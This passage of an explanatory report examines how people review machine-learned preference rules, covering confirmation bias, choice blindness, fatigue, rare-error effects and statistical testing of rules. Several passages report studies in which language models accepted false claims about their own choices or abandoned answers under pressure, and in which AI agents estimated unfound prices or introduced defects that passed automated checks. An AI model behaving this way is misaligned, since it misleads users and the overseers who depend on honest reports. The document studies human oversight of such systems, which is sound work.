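The software should therefore search for counterexamples and display them grouped by what they have in common. If most of the exceptions to the verbosity rule were requests for a quick fact, the reviewer could limit the rule instead of rejecting it. The counterexamples need a clear label and a count, because a large dataset will contain hundreds of exceptions even to a good rule. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022), a study of people working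 with AI agents, offers some support for showing contrasting cases. It reported benefits from counterfactual explanations (how the outcome would differ if something changed) and shortcomings in confidence scores.

Borderline cases show whether the reviewer and the system read a rule in the same way. A pair of answers that differ by ten words would reveal that the system treats "overly lengthy" as "longer". The phrase "only this task" can also be read in different ways. Tonni and Shahid tested three ways for software to decide whether a new request continues an old task, using 24 invented pairs of requests, 12 of which were continuations. Matching the task's name exactly recognised only three of the 12, while a measure of similarity in meaning accepted 23 of the 24 pairs as continuations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, recognised 11 of the 12 and accepted none of the other pairs, though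 its score may be too high because AI systems had also drafted and checked the labels. Even so, the same permission had three very different effects depending on the software, and an ordinary example would not have revealed this.

Finally, the reviewer should predict what the system will do in new cases before seeing its answer. People tend to check a rule on cases where they expect it to hold (the positive test strategy), so the software should propose cases where rival rules would give different answers. It can generate some of these, and the reviewer can add others that worry them, such as the medical question for the user who likes short replies about code. If a prediction is wrong, either the reviewer has misunderstood the rule or the system is misapplying it.

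New cases are more informative when reviewers are checking rules about their own preferences. A user shown a short and a long answer to a medical question can say which one they prefer, and that choice is evidence about where the rule applies. Without collecting new votes, a developer can only guess which answer thousands of voters would have chosen.

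## How does confirmation bias distort the review?

A reviewer who tests a rule on new cases has to choose the cases, interpret the results and decide when they have seen enough. Confirmation bias is the tendency to do these things in ways that favour what one already believes. The reviewer may test the rule only where they expect it to hold, read ambiguous choices as support for it, or accept it because it matches an earlier belief.

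Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments with number puzzles, personality judgements and photographs of faces. A 2026 experiment used AI feedback, but it tested whether people recognise their own choices, which is only part of reviewing a rule.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether they fitted. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. One 19-year-old began like this:

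| Numbers tried | Her reason | Did they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Yes |

She then announced that the rule was to add two each time. The actual rule was "three numbers in increasing order". All four of her sets fitted both rules, so she could not have learned from Wason's answers which was right. She could have found out by testing 1, 2, 3, which fits only the actual rule. Her next three announcements were also wrong, and all described evenly spaced numbers. Finally she tried 1, 4, 9, which aren't evenly spaced, and the "yes" led her to the right rule after 17 minutes.

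Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at the first attempt. They had tried eight sets of numbers on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. They had also tried far more sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. The ratio of conflicting to fitting sets averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

These figures don't show how often people get rules wrong in general, because Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead. The correct rule was so broad that it covered every obvious guess. The students also recovered quickly, with ten of the 13 who announced just one wrong rule giving the right one at their next attempt. But Wason told them when they were wrong, and a person who approves a mistaken preference rule usually isn't told.

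### When positive testing works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call the student's habit a positive test strategy: she tried cases that she expected to fit. They argue that this is often sensible, and that whether it works depends on how the proposed rule differs from the true one. Their argument applies directly to the user who likes short replies:

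| Proposed rule | What the user really prefers | Where the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies on every topic | Short replies about code | Inside the rule, for example on a medical question |
| Short replies about code | Short replies on every topic | Outside the rule, for example on a medical question |
| Short replies about code | Short replies at work, whatever the topic | Inside (code at home) and outside (other topics at work) |

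Positive testing can therefore catch an over-broad rule, and no other kind of testing can, because all of the rule's mistakes are in cases it covers. But the reviewer has to draw the tests from everything the rule covers, not just from more requests about code.

If a rule is too narrow, every positive test will confirm it, as in the 2-4-6 problem. Reviewers can create this error themselves. If they restrict a rule about short replies to code and then check it only on code, it will succeed every time. The harm is usually mild, because the user only keeps getting long replies on other topics, but it can be serious if the rule protects someone. If a user never wants their illness mentioned to anyone else and the assistant learns only "don't mention it in work emails", checking more work emails won't reveal the mistake.

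Klayman and Ha also calculate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error when the reviewer doesn't know whether the rule is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a user wants short replies to 20 of every 100 requests. The proposed rule also picks out 20, but only 15 of them are right, so it wrongly includes five requests and misses five others.

- A random test inside the rule exposes an error 5 times in 20, or 25% of the time.
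- A random test outside the rule exposes an error 5 times in 80, or about 6% of the time.

If the rule covers as many cases as the true preference, the ratio of these two rates is (1 − t)/t, where t is the share of cases to which the preference applies. Here t is 0.2, so the ratio is 4. Positive tests therefore have the advantage whenever the preference applies to fewer than half of all cases and the rule covers about as many cases as the preference. Klayman and Ha show that the same reasoning holds for noisy choices if the reviewer first subtracts the errors that even the best rule would make.

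To find the five missed requests, the reviewer can take the 20 requests where the user is known to have wanted a short reply and check whether the rule covers each one. This is more efficient than searching the 80 requests that the rule leaves out. Five of the 20 will fall outside the rule, again a rate of 25%. For a preference rule, this means looking up every recorded comparison in which the user picked the shorter reply, whatever the topic. If all the records concern code, the search will find no missed requests, and the reviewer will have to ask the user about new cases.

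### Evidence that fits too easily

Recorded choices are often ambiguous enough to support whatever rule the reviewer is checking. The person who preferred the chatbot answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, for example, chose the longer, more accurate and more cautious of the two. A reviewer checking a rule about length can count this as support, and so can a reviewer checking a rule about accuracy. But the choice doesn't favour either rule over the other, because both predicted it.

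Reviewers can also ask questions that produce this kind of evidence. Klayman and Ha describe experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, although introverts and extroverts give similar answers. Likewise, a reviewer who asks "When do long answers annoy you?" will get examples from almost any user, including one who usually likes long answers. In later experiments, people often chose more informative questions when they could, though they still preferred questions to which a "yes" would support their hypothesis.

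First impressions affect how people interpret what comes next. Kliegr and colleagues, who reviewed twenty cognitive biases that may affect how people read learned rules, cite a shopping experiment. When participants read a product's description before its price, 48% said they would buy it. When they saw the price first, only 22% did. The researchers attributed this to people distorting new information to fit the opinion they have already formed. A review screen that shows the rule before the votes may have a similar effect, although reviewing a rule is a rather different task from deciding whether to buy something.

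Reviewers can reasonably rely on earlier beliefs, but it is a mistake to count the same belief twice. The reviewer who favoured the code-only rule by 4 to 1 should have stayed 80% confident in it after seeing the 12 choices about code. If that belief leads them to read those choices as three times more likely under the code-only rule, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and their confidence to 92%, without any new information. If the reviewer is wrong, it will then take five contrary choices on other topics, instead of three, to make the general rule more likely.

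Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from confirmation bias. Kliegr and colleagues cite research that found that myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias, is unrelated to general intelligence. In another study, people who defined a good argument as one that facts can prove were more prone to myside bias. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that data analysts may therefore be more susceptible than the general population, but this assumes that analysts define a good argument that way.

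### Rules about oneself

Users reviewing their own rules are likely to ask whether a rule sounds like them, which is a weak test. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then gave them all the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, as if it were their individual result. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Many of the statements covered both possibilities, such as being sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. Later repetitions have mostly given similar results.

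A preference rule can be vague in the same way. "Prefers clear answers, but wants detail when the subject matters" describes nearly everyone and rarely predicts which of two answers a person would choose. A developer could test for this by showing users an unlabelled mixture of rules inferred for them and rules inferred for a stranger. If users approve both equally often, their approval doesn't show that the system has learned anything specific to them.

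People also defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the researchers then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. In a later study of moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

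Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people on the recruitment site Prolific each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of each person's pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

One participant judged two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned a link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer *is* a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

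The 9% figure probably understates how many people sensed that something was wrong. An explanation counted as detecting the swap only if the person explicitly said they hadn't chosen that answer, so criticising the answer wasn't enough. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size suggesting that some people notice a swap without reporting it. In a rule review, an error that the user notices but doesn't report has the same effect as one they miss.

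It is harder to say how often people would miss a false rule about themselves. Wu's participants judged short answers to other people's questions, and their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, so many of them may have had no strong preference to remember. The 18 detections also came from just 11 people, so the percentage is less certain than the number of trials (200) implies. Someone who hates emojis would surely be more likely to object to the rule "prefers emojis", but people could well miss a mistaken rule about a mild preference.

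The page in Wu's experiment showed only one answer, so participants could not compare it with the other. A review screen can show both answers and ask the user to choose again before revealing the recorded choice. Wu didn't test this, but it would at least give people a chance to notice if the record is wrong.

Approving a false rule may also help make it true. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If learned rules work the same way, a user who approves "prefers formal answers" by mistake may start choosing more formal answers, and the new data will seem to confirm the rule.

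Language models were not a dependable alternative. Wu told fifteen of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu repeated the test with only the choice in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. Newer models may do better on both tests.

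### Small samples and repeated rules

Kliegr and colleagues drew their twenty biases from general psychology and found no studies of them focused on machine learning. Their paper therefore offers hypotheses about how people review rules, which they recommend testing. Three of the biases seem especially relevant to someone reading a list of rules.

The crowd workers who ignored how many films a rule covered showed insensitivity to sample size. In the classic demonstration, people say whether a large or a small hospital will have more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples, but only 22% of participants got it right. Statistical training may not be enough to prevent the error, since researchers have also found it in psychologists who knew statistics.

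A worthless rule that is right half the time has about a 17% chance of scoring above 60% on ten comparisons, and less than a 2% chance on 100. A system that tests hundreds of rules on a few comparisons each will therefore find many that look good by luck.

Repetition makes statements more believable. In one experiment, people rated the same statements in several sessions, and their belief in both the true and the false ones rose. A list containing "prefers concise answers", "prefers brief replies" and "dislikes filler" may therefore seem to contain three findings, even though all three come from the same votes. Inverse Constitutional AI reduces this risk by keeping only one rule from each group of similar ones. Kliegr and colleagues infer that someone who has rejected a rule will be more willing to accept a similar one later. They cite work suggesting that information people first saw as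 negative can have a positive influence after only 30 minutes.

People also come to like things just because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The effect is strongest when each exposure lasts less than a second, so Kliegr and colleagues worry about analysts who scroll through thousands of rules. It is probably a minor concern for someone who reads five or thirty rules carefully.

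### What helps

A reviewer who is told to "try to prove the rule wrong" still has to think of a case that could do so. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that most people working on puzzles like Wason's fail to consider alternative rules, but that people can solve these puzzles without trying to disprove their own rule. In one variation on the 2-4-6 task, the experimenter sorted each set of numbers into DAX (increasing order) or MED (everything else) instead of answering yes or no. According to Klayman and Ha, participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to break their rule than in the yes-or-no version, yet they were much more successful. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests of each, so they covered both sides of the boundary.

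Asking reviewers to compare two rival rules is the most promising remedy for over-broad and over-narrow rules, because it lets people keep using positive testing. The screen would show "prefers short replies about code" next to "prefers short replies on every topic" and ask the reviewer to find a request that suits each rule. Someone testing the general rule is then likely to try a question unrelated to code. However, the software has to generate a sensible rival, and nobody seems to have measured how well this works with preference rules.

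In a study by Wolfe and Britt that Kliegr and colleagues describe, instructions to look for evidence for and against a claim reduced the share of participants who showed myside bias from 50% in the control group to 27.5%. That is a large improvement for one extra instruction, but more than a quarter of the people who received it still showed the bias. These figures measure how one-sided people's work was, not how often they reached the right conclusion.

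Explaining the bias to people seems to help less than changing what they do. Mumma and Wilson compared three remedies for the influence of first impressions in judgements like those clinicians make. Training people about the bias helped least. Considering the opposite helped about as much as taking notes on each piece of information before deciding. Notes are easy to add to a review screen and leave a record that a colleague can check.

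Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they can continue. Kliegr and colleagues report that slowing down or delaying the final judgement reduced confirmation bias in several studies. But requiring extra work doesn't always help. Lau and Coiera tested a health search tool that asked users to mark each document as evidence for, against or neutral, and the order of the documents still influenced their conclusions. That influence disappeared in another version, which partly reshuffled the documents to counteract the effect of order and required no extra work from users. Changing the order of rules and evidence may therefore be a better first step than adding compulsory questions.

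Predicting the system's answer before seeing it is another form of forcing. The best evidence for it comes from the apartment-price experiments, in which seeing the model's calculation did not harm people who had already made their own estimates. The choice of case still matters, because Wason's student could have correctly predicted the answer for 26, 28, 30 without learning anything.

The easiest remedy is to state a rule's accuracy as a natural frequency, such as "80 out of 100" instead of "80%". Kliegr and colleagues cite experiments in which natural frequencies reduced, and sometimes eliminated, errors in reasoning about probability. A count also makes it obvious when a rule is based on a single comparison, because "1 out of 1" looks much less impressive than "100%". Counts help less with "9 out of 10", which may still seem better than "80 out of 100", so Kliegr and colleagues recommend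 adding a range of plausible values, which a reviewer can read in seconds. The rule's true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87% for 80 out of 100, and between about 60% and 98% for 9 out of 10.

Most of the other remedies take more time. The students who solved Wason's task at the first attempt tried more than twice as many sets of numbers as the others before announcing a rule, but this didn't necessarily make them slower overall. Wason published the records of six students. The three who were right first time finished in 9, 10 and 16 minutes, while the three who began with a wrong rule took 17, 38 and 45. Six selected records are weak evidence, and the slower students continued only because Wason told them their rule was wrong. A reviewer who approves a rule after seeing four cases that fit it does save time, but leaves the user to deal with any mistakes later.

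Reviewers who look for evidence against every rule may also reject more sound ones, much as the warning in the dog-breed experiment lowered some groups' ratings of sound models. A trial of any of these remedies therefore needs to include sound rules.

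## How many rules can people review before errors slip through?

Taking notes, comparing rival rules and predicting the system's answer all take time for each rule. This is manageable for five rules, but preference-learning systems can produce hundreds. A longer list contains more wrong rules, so even a reviewer who is equally careful throughout will approve more of them. The reviewer may also become less careful as the review goes on.

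The rule counts below come from real rule-learning systems. Nobody seems to have measured how well people review a long list of preference rules, so the evidence about attention comes from related tasks, mainly searching images for rare objects and overseeing AI agents. These agents carry out multi-step tasks such as browsing the web or writing code.

### From five rules to 300,000

Findeis and colleagues looked for biases in preference data by having GPT-4o-mini write 400 candidate rules and test them on 1,000 comparisons, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. The researchers then went through the results by hand and picked out rules that suggested a bias, including the verbosity rule. They don't report how long this took or how many biased rules they overlooked, so we don't know how accurately they reviewed the 400 rules.

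Generating fewer rules has drawbacks. Henneking and Beger note that Inverse Constitutional AI has to draft many initial rules to give stable results. Findeis and colleagues warn that if the algorithm sorts its candidates into too few groups, good rules may never be tested, while more groups can produce duplicates. By default, the algorithm keeps only the five top-ranked rules, so it has already ruled out most candidates by the time a person sees any.

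Other kinds of rule learning produce far longer lists. In the 1990s, data-mining software could already find more association rules, such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk", than anyone could read. In *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) generated 292,129 rules from one heart disease dataset. The dataset had only 52 yes-or-no features, but these can form 22,100 groups of three and 270,725 groups of four. At two minutes per rule, reading them all would take about 9,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. Naik and colleagues call checking such rules one by one infeasible, and their software selected 400 of them for use.

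Those rules describe patterns in medical records, not preferences. But preference rules can also multiply if a system narrows over-broad ones by learning where each applies. Ten preferences with separate versions for ten topics and five kinds of user would make 500 rules.

### How long a rule takes

Ming and colleagues tested their display of classification rules on nine people, most of them graduate students in computer science. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, the participants completed 12 tasks using a list of 20 rules that described how a neural network predicted diabetes. They averaged about 74 seconds per task, and 95% of their answers were correct.

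The tasks tested whether participants could read the display. For example, participants had to identify which of several rules had the most data behind it, but they never had to find a rule that the network should not have learned. They took longer when they had to search through several rules and compare them, which is harder to avoid on a longer list. Ming and colleagues had checked that people could read and understand the display, but only for lists of fewer than 60 rules.

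Judging a rule should take longer than looking one up. A reviewer has to read the rule, its counts and at least a few comparisons, each with a prompt and two answers, so two minutes per rule would be quick. The fastest student in Wason's published records needed nine minutes for one rule. At that pace, 400 rules would take 60 hours.

### An invented review of 400 rules

Suppose that 20 of 400 rules are wrong, and that a reviewer has a detection rate of 70%, has a false-alarm rate of 10% and spends two minutes on each rule. Only the 400 comes from a real system. The results would be:

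- The reviewer catches 14 wrong rules (70% of 20) and approves the other six.
- The reviewer also rejects 38 sound rules (10% of 380).
- The work takes 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes.

The review reduces the share of wrong rules from 5% of the original list to 1.7% of the approved one. But 38 of the 52 rejected rules were sound, so a developer who discarded them all would lose almost three good rules for every bad one. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, other detection rates give these results:

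| Detection rate | Wrong rules caught, of 20 | Wrong rules approved | Share of approved rules that are wrong | Share of rejected rules that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 2.8% | 21% |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 5.0% | 5% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the reviewer still rejects 40 rules, but the approved list is no better than the original.

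Catching every wrong rule is much harder than catching most of them. If the reviewer's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, a detection rate of 90% gives only a 12% chance of catching all of 20 wrong rules. An even chance would require a rate of about 97%. On the same assumption, with the original rate of 70% and one wrong rule in every 20, the chance of missing at least one is 30% for a list of 20 rules, 51% for 40 and 83% for 100.

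A reviewer who reads rules one at a time can also miss conflicts between them, because someone who reaches rule 312 is unlikely to remember that rule 17 contradicts it. A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five rules, 190 for 20 and 79,800 for 400. At ten seconds per pair, checking all the pairs in a 400-rule list would take about 222 hours. Most pairs won't conflict, and software can count how often two rules favour different answers in the recorded comparisons. But some conflicts appear only in requests that aren't in the data.

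### Fatigue

The calculation assumes that the reviewer checks every rule equally well. But reviewers may tire, miss wrong rules because such rules are rare, or decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. All of these would look like careless approval, but they would need different remedies.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people can't oversee a system effectively unless they can keep their attention on it. They give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. Approving hundreds of rules in a row seems likely to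 have a similar effect, but both papers rely on earlier research and don't measure how quickly attention declines.

In one recent experiment, people got better at fixing errors over time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, even though their physical arousal, measured by a watch, gradually declined. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted.

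Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the others, so feedback and practice may have outweighed any tiredness. Someone reviewing preference rules rarely gets such feedback, and 13 hours of review would be much more tiring than six short tasks. If fatigue is the problem, reviewers should catch fewer errors as they move down the list and improve again after a break. Giving each reviewer the rules in a different order would make that decline visible and stop the same rules from always coming last.

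### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

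Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, items in luggage X-rays and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Targets can be rarer in these jobs than in most laboratory experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put their prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

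A change in response bias may explain part of the effect, since people become readier to answer "nothing here" when that is nearly always right. Attention matters too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which a target appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Its conclusion suggests that the effects of rare errors and fatigue are hard to separate in practice, because a long run of sound rules is also boring.

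The effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. The only successful remedy was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback, but this also raised the number of false alarms. A second reviewer or a compulsory delay may therefore help less with a long list of rules than a developer would expect.

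The low-prevalence effect also makes human review less efficient as rule-learning systems improve. Suppose reviewers had the same miss rates as the people in the 2005 experiment. If 200 of 400 rules were wrong, they would miss 14 and catch 186, spending about four minutes per catch. If only four were wrong, they would miss about one and catch about three, spending nearly five hours per catch. They would miss fewer wrong rules in the second case, so the better system is still an improvement, but they would spend almost all of their time on sound rules.

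These percentages probably don't apply to rule review. Someone searching an X-ray has to find an object hidden among others, while someone reviewing rules can see each rule and has to recognise whether it is wrong. But a reviewer who has just approved 50 sound rules may still expect the next one to be sound and read it less critically.

### Saving effort

Skimming may be a sensible choice for a reviewer. In the invented review, 800 minutes of work catches 14 wrong rules, or one every 57 minutes. If fixing the consequences of approving a typical wrong rule would take less time than that, careful checking isn't worth the time. But most of the harm from a wrong rule falls on the system's users, not on the reviewer who spends time checking.

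Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running their experiment. The users said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. One recalled deciding after some initial checks, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it." Some cut back on purpose, and one of them called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had been checking less, including one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections from a few people, but they show that people sometimes choose to skim.

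*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their job resembles rule review in that both involve checking a written claim against evidence before approving or rejecting it.

Naito expresses the limit as

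V × L ≤ C

- V is the number of items to review.
- L is the time that a proper review of one item takes.
- C is the reviewer's available time.

Reviewing 400 rules at two minutes each takes 800 minutes (V × L). A reviewer with only four hours can check 120 rules properly and leave the other 280, or spend 36 seconds on each of the 400. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it can't predict how many more errors someone makes at 36 seconds than at two minutes. But it does show that approving all 400 rules in an afternoon requires a much shallower review.

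*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested the effect of higher stakes using image searches in which some targets earned a bigger reward than others. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets more quickly and accurately, but when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. This suggests that saving effort isn't the only reason people miss errors. Telling reviewers which rules matter most would probably help, but they may still overlook errors they don't expect.

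### What people miss when they oversee AI agents

Like rule reviewers, people who oversee AI agents have to decide whether to accept plausible work they didn't do themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

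In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common mistake was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

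The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. Reviewers could accept a wrong but plausible preference rule for the same reason.

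For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the ordinary one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were wrong:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

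The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (about 54%) with either display, so the new display didn't improve detection. The two extra correct judgements came from a drop in false alarms, as participants rejected two sound answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The effect on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the effect on speed could be zero. Even so, the rise in confidence is a warning for anyone who designs a screen for reviewing rules. If people finish sooner and feel surer of their decisions, the developer may conclude that they can handle a longer list, even though they are missing just as many errors.

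In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people often failed to fix defects that automated checks didn't expose. Each participant received two correct programs, two with a defect that the automated checks exposed, and two with a "silent" defect that passed those checks. People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

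In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

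A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds for rules, reviewers would struggle to stay alert through a long list, because almost every wrong rule in the invented review would follow a sound one.

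A preference rule may be wrong without anything on the screen showing it. Reviewing rules should otherwise be easier than overseeing an agent, because each rule is a single sentence and the reviewer doesn't have to follow a long series of steps. But it can also be harder, because people may disagree about whether a system should prefer longer answers, whereas a program either handles refunds correctly or doesn't.

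The biggest gap in the evidence is how well people review large numbers of rules. Participants in the two controlled studies judged six or eight pieces of work, and at least half of those were faulty. The studies therefore can't show what happens after 300 rules, or when only one rule in 20 is wrong. Researchers could test the effect of length by giving people lists of 20, 100 and 400 rules with the same share of planted errors. They could test the effect of rarer errors by keeping the length fixed and changing that share.

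## What can automated tests check?

Software can apply the same check to five rules or 400, and it can compare each rule with thousands of recorded choices. But each test detects a particular kind of error, so a rule can pass one test and fail another. Researchers have tried two of the methods below, predicting choices and checking a description's wording, on learned preference rules. The evidence for the other methods comes from assistant memory, reward models and training with written grading criteria.

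### Predicting choices

The most basic test is whether a rule predicts what people chose. Inverse Constitutional AI checks this by counting each rule's correct, incorrect and irrelevant votes and keeping the rules with the best record.

Findeis and colleagues measured how much this step matters by replacing it with a random draw from the candidate rules. The table shows how many choices a model then reproduced with the resulting list:

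| Choices to reproduce | With testing and filtering | With a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers preferred | 92.2% | 69.4% |
| The same preferences reversed | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| AlpacaEval with reversed labels | 66.4% | 40.8% |

No other tested change to the algorithm did as much damage, which supports counting votes. But the algorithm counts votes on the same comparisons that produced the rules, not on held-out data, and then picks the highest-scoring rules out of many, so a high score is partly luck. Only the AlpacaEval figures come from comparisons that the algorithm had not used.

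Sometimes there is too little data to hold any back for testing, as Findeis and colleagues found with their two Chatbot Arena users and with two groups of PRISM participants. They considered this acceptable for describing the data, but a rule that hasn't been tested on separate data is a weak basis for action. If a user has cast 12 votes, a rule that applies to all of them but is no better than a coin flip has a 7% chance of matching at least nine. If the software tries 20 such rules, and their scores are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one matches nine or more.

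With more data, a developer can hold back people as well as comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a language model to write criteria for what people like in personalised answers, and a regression to weight them. It then tested the result on participants whose choices had played no part in either step. The weighted criteria predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common choice. This shows that the criteria apply to new people, which a random split of the comparisons would not show.

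No rule could predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. When ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of them, and in 74% of those where they had first expressed a strong preference. A perfect rule could do somewhat better than 74%, because it would be compared with one set of inconsistent choices rather than two. If people follow a stable preference with the same probability each time, 74% agreement means that about 85% of individual choices follow it.

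Testing whether rules predict held-out choices is a good way to catch rules that fit the data only by chance. It doesn't catch unwanted rules, and it doesn't catch over-broad rules if the held-out choices come from the same source as the choices the rules were inferred from. It may catch a misapplied rule, but only if the test uses the same model that will apply the rule in practice.

### Luck among many rules

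A useless rule, which is right half the time, can score well by luck. To guard against this, a developer might accept a rule only if a useless one would have at most a 5% chance of scoring as well. On 100 comparisons, this means at least 59 matches. But if the software tests 400 useless rules at the 5% level, about 20 will pass (400 × 0.05).

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 400 rules, the new level is 0.05/400 = 0.000125, which keeps the chance that any useless rule passes at 5% or less. The pass mark rises from 59 to 69 matches out of 100.

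The correction would remove almost all rules with a true accuracy of 60% along with the useless ones, because such a rule has about a 62% chance of reaching 59 matches but only a 4% chance of reaching 69. More data solves this problem. On 1,000 comparisons, the corrected pass mark is about 56%, and these rules would nearly always pass.

The developer has to divide the significance level by the number of rules tested, not the number shown to a reviewer. If the software tests 400 rules, shows the best five and divides a 5% level by five, it is using a 1% level, and about four of the 400 rules would pass even if all of them were useless.

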